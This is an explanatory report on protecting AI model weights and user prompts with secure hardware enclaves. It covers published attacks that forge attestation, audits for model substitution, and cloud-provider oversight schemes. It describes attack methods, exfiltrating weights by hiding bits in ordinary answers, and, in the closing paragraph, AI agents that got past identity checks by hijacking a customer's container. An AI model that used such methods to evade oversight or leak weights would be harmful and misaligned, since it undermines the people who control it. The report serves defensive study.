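While the enclave runs, the processor encrypts everything it writes to the server's memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. It also blocks the host operating system and the hypervisor from the enclave's memory, and disables debugging features that would let an administrator watch the program. AMD's processors use a table to record the access rules for every four-kilobyte page of memory. A small separate security processor, which runs only AMD's firmware, sets up this table.

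The weights then have to reach the accelerators. If an accelerator has its own protection, it can share an encryption key with the enclave, so anyone watching the connection sees only ciphertext. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers also encrypt the links between up to eight accelerators. A provider could instead reserve an ordinary accelerator for the enclave's exclusive use, but the data would cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't completely secure.

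The enclave then has to give a remote computer evidence that these steps took place. It creates a new key pair, keeping the private key and sharing the public key so that others can encrypt messages to it. The hardware produces a report containing the measurements and the public key, and signs it with a secret attestation key whose certificate can be traced back to the manufacturer. NVIDIA builds this attestation key into each accelerator at the factory. An NVIDIA service checks the reports from the accelerator and the main processor against a list of approved values.

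Finally, the enclave sends its report to a key-management service. If the signature is genuine and the measurements match the developer's policy, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The provider's programs carry these messages because the enclave has no other outside connection, but only the enclave can decrypt the reply. It can then decrypt the weights and start answering requests.

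The arrangement depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who copied it could sign a false report that describes a secure machine and contains their own public key, and then receive the key that decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer.

### Protecting the notes and protecting the weights

These steps protect the weights from the provider, but they don't necessarily protect the hospital's notes. If the provider's ordinary servers decrypt the hospital's connection before passing the notes to the enclave, the provider can read them. To prevent this, the hospital's own software has to check the enclave's report and encrypt the notes with the public key in that report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the weights and protecting the customer's data as independent goals.

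The hospital also needs to know what the program in the enclave does with the notes. Attestation only identifies the program, and the hardware protects a program that logs every prompt just as well as one that deletes every prompt. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. The most direct way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file and so the same measurement. If the developer alone controls the build, the hospital has to trust that the developer added nothing.

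Enclave code is easier to publish if it contains no secrets. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave runs a general loader that receives the model as encrypted data. The developer can let anyone inspect the loader without revealing anything about the model, and can use the same loader for many models.

The key service may be the weakest point in protecting the weights. The provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider could technically bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can run the service on a machine it owns, but building one securely is difficult. It can also keep the key inside an enclave, as RAND in effect requires at its two highest security levels. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

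The developer must also withdraw permission from old versions of the loader. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw and use the flaw to steal the weights. That version would still pass attestation because it is genuine. The design protects only finished models that are answering requests. If the developer trained the model outside an enclave, unencrypted copies of the weights may still exist elsewhere, and those would be easier to steal.

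### The cost in speed

NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with B300 accelerators and Intel's TDX, with protection on and then off. The tests used prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens and seven levels of load, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Protection reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 1.0% to 7.5%. The largest loss occurred with the shorter prompts and 128 simultaneous requests, and the loss never exceeded 3.6% with the longer prompts.

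The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Only 2 of the 14 results reached that level, and the average was about 96%. In the worst case, a developer would need about 8% more accelerators to do the same work.

The main source of slowdown is the extra encryption each time the processor hands work to an accelerator, so work sent in many small pieces slows down more than work sent in a few large ones. NVIDIA tested serving software with several changes that reduce this slowdown, and a developer using other software might see a larger one. The test also covers only one model on one type of server. NVIDIA measured the delay before the first token but left it out of the published table. Forough and colleagues, who are independent of NVIDIA, still list the overhead of protected accelerators among the open problems for large language models.

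### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker with access to the circuit board can put a device called an interposer between the processor and the memory modules. In late 2025, researchers described three attacks that use interposers. Two of them exploit server processors' deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data in the same location.

Deterministic encryption lets an observer recognise when a value repeats. Suppose a program signing a message looks up one of 16 known values, depending on four bits of its secret key. An observer who knows the encrypted form of all 16 can see which one the program fetched, and so learns the four bits without decrypting anything. The rest of the key leaks in the same way.

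Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided this weakness and could detect tampering, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up those protections so that servers could protect a terabyte. A large model does not fit in 512 megabytes, so AI services depend on the weaker design.

#### Battering RAM and WireTap

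Battering RAM is an attack that changes what the processor reads. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that passes the server's checks during start-up and can then redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt protected memory or put back old contents. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. The attack works on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP in servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. It also gets around the fixes Intel and AMD released for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team that used about $10 of equipment.

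Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer for WireTap, which only observes memory traffic, from second-hand electronics and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. The machine was in "fully trusted status" (researchers quoted by The Hacker News, 2025), so a customer checking its attestation report would have seen nothing wrong. This attack also targeted DDR4 memory.

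#### TEE.fail and NVIDIA's attestation

The WireTap researchers and their colleagues then extended the method to DDR5, the memory newer servers use, in an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier work had estimated that equipment for this kind of attack cost around $170,000. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 and needed only simple tools. The attack also requires modifying the host's operating system, which a provider already controls.

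*TEE.fail* describes how researchers extracted a key from a fifth-generation Intel Xeon that let them sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. According to Intel's October 2025 announcement of the same name, the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide it from someone monitoring the memory bus.

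An attacker can use the stolen Intel key away from the machine it came from, so they could buy a server, extract its key at home and then sign reports for any computer. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application with no protection. They presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA accelerator in another computer as their own, and used their false Intel report to hide the substitution, so they didn't need to break an NVIDIA chip. A secured server therefore needs something that ties the two reports to the same machine, which the main processor was supposed to do in the arrangement they attacked. A developer that relied on these reports to release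 its weights would have sent the key to the attacker.

### Fabricked: an attack through the firmware

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires no access to the circuit board. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, as any cloud provider can. AMD's security design explicitly treats both as untrusted.

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips joined by an internal network. When the server starts, the motherboard's firmware sets up part of this network, which determines where requests for certain addresses go. The firmware should then send the security processor a request to lock these settings, but the security processor didn't check that the request had been sent. Malicious firmware could leave the settings unlocked and later divert the security processor's messages.

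Schlüter and colleagues used this to interfere with the table of access rules for memory. When the security processor tried to set up the table, its messages never reached the memory, but the processor still reported success. The table kept whatever the attacker had put there, so the attacker could give the hypervisor permission to change the protected virtual machine's records.

The researchers used this power to start an altered virtual machine and give it the measurement of the genuine one. The forged attestation report passed every time. In another attack, they switched on a debugging mode after the virtual machine had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and change all of the virtual machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success because they had to overwrite an encrypted setting without knowing the key. Over 1,006 experiments, they needed 1.97 attempts on average,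 which took 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine couldn't detect the failed attempts.

AMD accepted responsibility for this flaw and fixed it in firmware. Its advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs administrator rights, although the technology is meant to protect customers from people with those rights. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with an attack that can read a virtual machine's memory.

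The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. The server maker Thomas-Krenn's list *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the corrected firmware for two generations of processors to November and December. The flaw became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Such delays normally protect customers by giving providers time to install a fix. Here, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, the provider may be the attacker, and it has to learn of the flaw before its customers do.

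Customers can now partly protect themselves by checking the version of AMD's security firmware, which is included in the attestation. Thomas-Krenn lists the lowest version a customer should accept for each processor, and a key service can withhold weights from machines running older firmware.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, later used the same internal network to make AMD's security processor write values an attacker had chosen. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found a different flaw and warn that SEV-SNP's integrity protection fails if the provider leaves on simultaneous multithreading, a common feature that lets one processor core run two tasks at once. These attacks don't show that Intel's chips are safer, because Schlüter and colleagues couldn't run the equivalent experiments on TDX with so little public information about it. Google's reviewers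 found no weakness of this kind in TDX but complained about the same lack of information.

### A secure connection to the wrong machine

In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden described a flaw in the connection between the customer and the enclave. Customers usually combine attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. The attestation report shows that a genuine machine somewhere is running the right software, but the customer also needs to know that they are connected to that machine.

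An attacker can exploit the gap by letting the customer check a legitimate server while diverting the data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven cryptographic methods of tying a report to its connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects products including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the private AI service that Meta built for WhatsApp. It has an official identifier and a high severity rating, and an internet standards group is adding formal verification to its work on the protocol.

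Encrypting data directly to the public key in the enclave's report, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, should make diversion harder, because an attacker who only forwards a report doesn't have the matching private key. This helps only if the enclave that created the keys is sound. If the attacker has broken one genuine machine, perhaps with an interposer, a diverted customer could receive a valid report and encrypt everything to a key the attacker controls.

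### From the laboratory to a data centre

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Intel and AMD with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Outside the promise |
| WireTap | Physical access | Second-hand electronics | Intel with DDR4 | An attestation key | Outside the promise |
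| TEE.fail | Physical access and the host's operating system | Under $1,000 | Recent Intel Xeons, AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, a signing key on AMD | Outside the promise |
| Fabricked | The host's firmware and hypervisor | None | AMD Zen 5; AMD also patched Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Access to protected memory, forged reports | Firmware update |
| Diversion | Control of the connection and a compromised machine | None | A flaw in the protocol, not in one chip | Data meant for a genuine server | – |

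The researchers ran these experiments on their own machines or on test systems. Schlüter and colleagues used a single Zen 5 processor on a motherboard that accepts altered firmware. They didn't try a rented server, because providers stop customers from replacing the firmware and a mistake could have ruined the machine. Chuang and colleagues attacked real software, but according to the forum post, they used a non-production copy of one service and a test version of another. None of these experiments shows that anyone has stolen a model or a prompt from a commercial AI service.

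However, a provider wouldn't face the obstacles that limited the researchers, because it controls the building and the firmware and may even design its own motherboards. An outsider would first have to get past the guards or take over the firmware updates. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of what a malicious provider could do with the affected chips, but much weaker evidence of the danger from anyone else.

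A real attack might also go unnoticed. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and Fabricked can switch on a virtual machine's debugging mode without the machine detecting it.

Most of the memory-bus experiments extracted short keys, not AI models. They still matter for the security of weights, because an attacker can use a false report to get the key to the entire model from the key service. Schlüter and colleagues also cite two earlier attacks on SEV-SNP, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used visible ciphertext to recover a neural network's weights and its users' inputs.

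### Should the promise cover physical access?

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and didn't plan to issue the usual public identifier for a security flaw. It cites a 2021 technical paper in which it said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, if the attacker has physical access.

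The chip makers' position is reasonable. They published the limits in advance, and a chip that resisted every physical attack would cost more or protect less memory. Large data centres also have guards, cameras and locked racks, so a dishonest technician would have to install a device without anyone noticing. TEE.fail would also require control of the host's software.

But customers buy this hardware largely because they don't want to rely on the provider. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes trusted execution environments as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. If the company that runs the chip can open the server and defeat the security, the separation depends on that company choosing not to. Irregular describes services in which "no party needs to trust another", which is more than Intel or AMD promises. Irregular's paper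 with Anthropic is more cautious and lists physical attacks among the risks a service inherits from its hardware.

Secure hardware defends well against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor from abroad, or an employee who can log in to servers but not physically open them, but poorly against a provider that has decided to cheat or a state that can send its own technicians. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible attackers. Someone in the supply chain could also install an interposer in a server before it reaches the provider.

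On this question, critics are right about how the makers market the technology, though the makers are right about what its specifications cover. Chuang and colleagues conclude on their conference poster: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." A hospital that chose the technology to avoid trusting its cloud would therefore still have to trust it.

Cheaper attack equipment matters little for AI when a hyperscaler or a state runs the machines, because the old estimate of $170,000 would never have deterred either. It matters more when nobody knows who runs them, as in some blockchain networks that let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation. A developer that rents from a little-known neocloud, or through a reseller, is closer to that situation than one that rents from Amazon.

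### What customers and makers can do

Firmware updates can fix flaws such as Fabricked, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't update the memory encryption in its current processors. Some newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered memory, but TEE.fail only reads memory, and one of the processors it broke belongs to a generation that has the mode. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers recommend non-deterministic encryption, more randomness in each encrypted block and faster memory connections that are harder to tap. Much of this will require new hardware.

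Until then, customers can check where a processor is. Intel says that a platform's owner can identify, during attestation, which processors it controls. A customer could then release secrets only to processors on a list from a provider it trusts. Several blockchain services were introducing such checks after TEE.fail. The list would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a server kept at home. It would also address the diversion problem, because customers would reject reports from machines not on the list.

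However, relying on the list means trusting the provider again, because the provider has to say which processors are in its buildings and keep interposers out of them. The list can show a developer that its model is running in Microsoft's data centre, but not that Microsoft's staff haven't tampered with the server. A developer that wants more assurance could own the servers and rent only the space, or have its own staff inspect the servers, but it would still have to trust whoever guards the building between visits.

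These measures also protect some secrets better than others. To read a hospital's notes directly from memory, an attacker needs an interposer in the server that handles them, and might have to alter many servers to get every patient's notes. A model's weights are the same on every server that runs it, so a thief needs to succeed only once. The model's developer therefore has more reason than the hospital to add defences that still work after the hardware's protections have failed, such as a strict limit on how much data can leave the building.

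## Audits of AI services in use

Researchers audit AI services in use by sending them requests and studying the answers. This can show something about what providers do, which laboratory attacks don't. Researchers have mostly tried to find out whether a provider runs the model it advertises.

A provider can save money by quantising the model it advertises, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, or by substituting a smaller model from the same family. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also lists fine-tuned variants and models from unrelated families as possible substitutes, and notes that a provider may make any of these changes unintentionally. The customer sees only the text and can rarely tell from a single answer which model wrote it.

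### Comparing a service with the published weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a service runs the model it claims to run. For an open-weight model, the auditor runs the published weights on a trusted machine, sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to that machine and to the service, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can give different answers. The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If the service runs the right model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other. The auditor repeats the calculation on many pairs of samples from the reference model alone to see how large a difference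 chance can produce.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught a typical quantised or watermarked model 77% of the time. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words that identifies text as coming from a particular service. The test always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it missed some swaps about a quarter of the time.

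In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving a Llama model. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. With a 1% false-alarm rate per endpoint, we would expect fewer than one such result by chance. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while all of Microsoft's and Together AI's passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, although the researchers didn't share the results with the company before publication. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, so the test may have missed a real difference in its endpoints.

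The test shows that two sets of answers differ, but not why. When the researchers asked for three continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews, Perplexity's Llama gave the same publisher and year every time, while the reference model's answers varied. Perplexity may have been running the right weights with less randomness than the researchers requested.

### Substitutes that answer only some requests

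A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's odd or repeated prompts and use the right model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using natural questions and asking each only once. The provider could instead escape detection by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for that case. The auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how improbable each answer is. Honest providers choose different temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model picks words) and may add hidden instructions. These choices shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method therefore adjusts for a single overall temperature and counts the answers that remain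 more than three standard deviations less probable than expected. It flags the service if it finds more of these answers than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Audits of 200 requests raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. The researchers then simulated dishonest services in which another model answered 10% of requests. The test caught at least 69% of these services in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was one version older than the advertised Qwen model. Under ordinary user settings, the test caught that substitute 69% of the time when the answers came from an outside company, but never when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

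Adapted versions of the two older tests caught none of the 10% substitutions after the researchers calibrated them to accept the same legitimate configurations. This doesn't overturn the 2024 results, but it shows that a test's performance depends heavily on which configurations the auditor counts as honest. Gao and colleagues accepted only the published weights at two levels of precision, so an endpoint could fail because of an unusual setting. The newer false-alarm rate is also open to question, because the researchers identified honest endpoints from providers' descriptions and a short probe, without seeing which model was running.

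All these methods need the weights, or at least trustworthy samples, of the advertised model. For closed models, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the developers' official services as the reference. The paper studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. It found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three in depth.

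Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Another three were suspiciously far from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a test of medical knowledge through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports the claim of substitution without proving it, and doesn't show what the operator intended. The result is strong evidence that customers of these resellers often don't get what they pay for. It is weak evidence about the hyperscalers, because the researchers deliberately left out documented sellers such as Microsoft.

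### Moonshot's comparison of vendors

Developers of open-weight models also have a reason to check vendors' services, because users may blame the model for a vendor's mistakes. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, publicly compares companies that serve its open-weight model Kimi K2. It focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to make other software search the web or run a program. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test in a separate evaluation toolkit, sends a vendor the same conversations Moonshot used. It then compares when the model calls a tool, and what the call contains, with the results from Moonshot's own service.

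*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors' behaviour was only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong settings for how the model chooses words caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users reported. The company then fixed two of those settings in its own service, but still found widespread differences between its service and others. Its newer set of checks includes long mathematics problems, which reveal faults that short tests miss. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so few customers will run it before choosing a vendor.

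A vendor can fail such a comparison despite trying hard to pass it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one engineer debugged Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, free software that many providers use to serve models. The engineer was trying to match Moonshot's own service, which had made thousands of calls without a formatting error.

Moonshot has a commercial stake in the test because it also sells access to Kimi. It uses its own service as the standard, and its announcement *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes that service alongside the results. However, the test is open source, so a vendor that disputes its score can run it again.

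### Faults that look like substitution

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that an AI service can get worse without a change of model. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A second fault, on servers with Google's TPUs, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

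An outside auditor could easily have missed the first fault in its early weeks. When a fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is a 20% chance that 200 independent requests include no affected answer. These requests weren't independent, because a user whose first message went to the right server was likely to stay there. The same routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

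An auditor who noticed the strange answers could reasonably have suspected that a cheaper model was producing them. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, but outsiders can't verify this. Accidents are still the more plausible explanation, because Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers code that reproduces the third fault, and inserting Thai characters wouldn't save money.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A service that completely hides prompts from its operator would make such faults even harder to trace.

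### Rerunning a sample of answers

Someone who has the weights can learn much more from each answer by repeating the computation, but rounding again makes this difficult. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a small fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model writes. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. The checker later runs the finished text through the same model and compares the values. Computers store these values as leading digits and an exponent, like 6.02 × 10²³. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the leading digits are too far apart where the exponents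 agree.

Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method made no errors in tests that covered changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. But the researchers chose the limits after studying the numerical errors in those same tests, so it may do somewhat worse elsewhere. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was also small.

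Checking is fast because a chip can process a finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that used TOPLOC to check text generated on machines the organisers didn't trust. The checks ran up to 100 times faster than the generation. The machines' owners lost rewards for bad outputs and didn't know which outputs the organisers would check, so they had a reason to be honest throughout.

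A TOPLOC fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a small model and then run the large one over it once, which takes much less computation than writing with the large one. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, addresses this by checking the choice of each token. If the checker knows the seed, the starting value for the provider's random numbers, it can repeat the choice as well as the calculation. Over 98% of tokens then matched exactly, and where rounding changed one, there were usually only two or three alternatives. The checker measures how much higher its own choice scored than the provider's and averages this over many tokens.

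Token-DiFR leaves little room for cheating. In one experiment, it detected a quantised model with an adjusted temperature that had passed a simpler check based on the average probability of its words. Token-DiFR did worse when the checker had to allow for several kinds of chip. For one model, Token-DiFR's standard score could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0.

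| Method | What the checker needs | What it detected in the developers' tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Samples from the right model and about ten answers per prompt | A typical quantised or watermarked model, 77% of the time | 5% |
| API-TAIL | The weights and 200 answers | 10% substitution, with a median of 99% over 16 settings | At most 6.9% |
| TOPLOC | The weights and the provider's fingerprints | Every change of model or prompt | None |
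| Token-DiFR | The weights, the seed and the provider's method of choosing words | 4-bit weights, almost perfectly within 300 tokens | 1% |
| Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint method like TOPLOC | The weights and the provider's fingerprints | 4-bit weights, almost perfectly within 2 tokens | 1% |

The reruns take far less computation than cryptographic proofs. A hospital can't use them on a closed model, but the model's developer can use them to check whether a cloud provider runs the model correctly. When a change is subtle, Token-DiFR judges thousands of tokens as one batch, so it could detect that a provider routinely uses a compressed model but miss a single altered summary.

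### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a server could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. Where the model could plausibly continue with either of two words, the intruder's software picks one to represent a 0 and the other to represent a 1. The answers still read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes rerunning answers to detect this. With a fixed seed, the model and the random numbers determine each word, so a hidden message shows up as too many unexpected words.

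If an intruder could hide one bit in every token, leaking two terabytes of weights would take 16 trillion tokens. With a checker in place, if rounding left a free choice between two words for only 2% of tokens, the leak would take 800 trillion. The checker would have to run on a machine that the intruder didn't control.

### Private AI services

None of these checks can show whether a provider reads or keeps the prompts, because copying a prompt doesn't change the answer. Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that is supposed to make such copying impossible. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in late 2025, runs on the company's TPUs. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages. All three rely on secure hardware and attestation, and therefore on the chip makers. The table describes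 what outsiders could examine at the end of 2025.

| Service | What the company had published | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Source code for some security-critical parts, a research environment and a public log | How the released software behaves, and what the log contains | That the running programs match the source code, and that the unpublished code is harmless |
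| Google | A summary of a review by the security company NCC Group | Very little beyond the summary | Nearly all of the service's own code, and the protections in the TPUs |
| Meta | Two detailed outside reviews | The reviewers' findings and Meta's responses | That the running programs match the code the reviewers read |

The recurring gap is that neither Apple nor Meta had a reproducible build for its whole service. Trail of Bits, a security company that reviewed Meta's service, rated the lack of one at Meta a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor. Meta has since made some progress on this.

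The same review found that an attacker could reuse old attestation reports, a flaw that Meta fixed. Before the fix, someone who had physically extracted a key from one server could have gone on impersonating that server inside Meta's network.

These services try to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. They route each request through a separate company, which knows who sent it but can't read it, and which hides the sender's identity from the AI service. Trail of Bits also found that a malicious server could give each WhatsApp user a different encryption key and recognise users by their keys. Apple avoids this by publishing its keys in the public log, but its users must still trust the relay companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, not to help Apple identify them.

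Apple goes furthest in checking its hardware. It photographs and X-rays circuit boards during manufacturing, compares them with reference images and later re-examines a sample of the machines in use. This could reveal an added device such as an interposer, but outsiders have to trust Apple to carry out the inspections and act on the results.

Smaller companies make similar promises. Cohere's *Security Model* says that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read prompts sent to its encrypted service, and that its virtual-machine image comes from an open-source, reproducible build. If so, outsiders can check more of Cohere's own code than of Apple's or Meta's. Cohere acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed-source, that attackers with deep physical access remain a risk, and that an observer can still see the timing and size of requests.

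### How long a result lasts

An audit covers only the requests the auditor sent, at the time it sent them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller that passed their tests could change its model afterwards, since none of the resellers documents where it sends requests. Four of the 17 services they identified shut down before the study was finished. A provider can also behave well only under test conditions. For example, anyone can use Token-DiFR without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, but a provider could then run the full model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others.

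An audit can miss a change made outside the part of the service it tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in 2026 to three changes in its coding tool and related products. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software reaches the model. An audit of the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though users of the coding tool got worse results.

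Code reviews go out of date as well. The flaw in the connection between customers and secure hardware, which affected Meta's service, became public in July 2026, after both reviews. Apple has since extended its service to Google's cloud and NVIDIA's chips, so an examination of the original machines doesn't cover the new ones.

Frequent audits would catch more of these changes, and statistical audits are cheap. One API-TAIL audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a suitable chip. A customer that ran one every day would pay the provider under $60 a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the customer would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the provider were honest, so it should repeat a failed audit before accusing the provider.

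## Cloud providers as overseers: laws, proposals and what providers can see

Audits let customers check whether a provider is treating them honestly, and some researchers and governments want providers to check on their customers too. Rules for the most powerful models depend largely on developers' own reports, and a developer that wants to avoid a rule has a reason to leave things out. Its cloud provider can see without those reports that a customer has rented thousands of chips for three months, and can switch them off.

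### Four roles

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compare this role to that of airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to let certain people board.

| Role | What the provider would do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and machines from theft and attack | Mostly the state of its own systems |
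| Record keeper | Keep high-level records of how much computing each customer uses | Who rented which chips, and for how long |
| Verifier | Check a customer's identity and some of its claims about its work | The type and size of the job, and sometimes its code or data |
| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off customers that break the rules | Enough to justify the decision |

Providers already do much of what the first two rows describe, because they sell security and bill their customers. Verification and enforcement would change their relationship with customers much more. Heim and colleagues would limit the scheme to work that costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so it would hardly affect a hospital renting a few servers. Under the scheme, providers would pass information to a government only where the law required it.

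The scheme is weakest where the developer owns the machines, as Google, Meta and SpaceX do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own computing, so that no company could avoid them by calling a training run internal. But the company would then be overseeing itself, and the government would again depend on the developer's own report.

### Knowing the customer

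Banks have long had to establish who their clients are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to the most advanced chips.

The duty would apply only to customers whose chips perform more than a threshold number of operations in total. A provider can estimate this total from the customer's bill. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 1,000 of them rented for 30 days can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴. The actual number would be lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times that maximum.

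For customers above the threshold, the provider would check identities, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government would have to review the threshold regularly, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether. A country that has sold a chip can't take it back or control its use, but a provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut off the customer's access at any time. They also feared that a ban would cost American companies business and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere.

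They also had AI agents in mind. A model that tried to rent machines for itself would fail an identity check that required a real company or person behind every account. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents could avoid such a check. The agents in that attack took over a container that one of Modal's customers was already running, so checking who had opened the account would not have revealed them.

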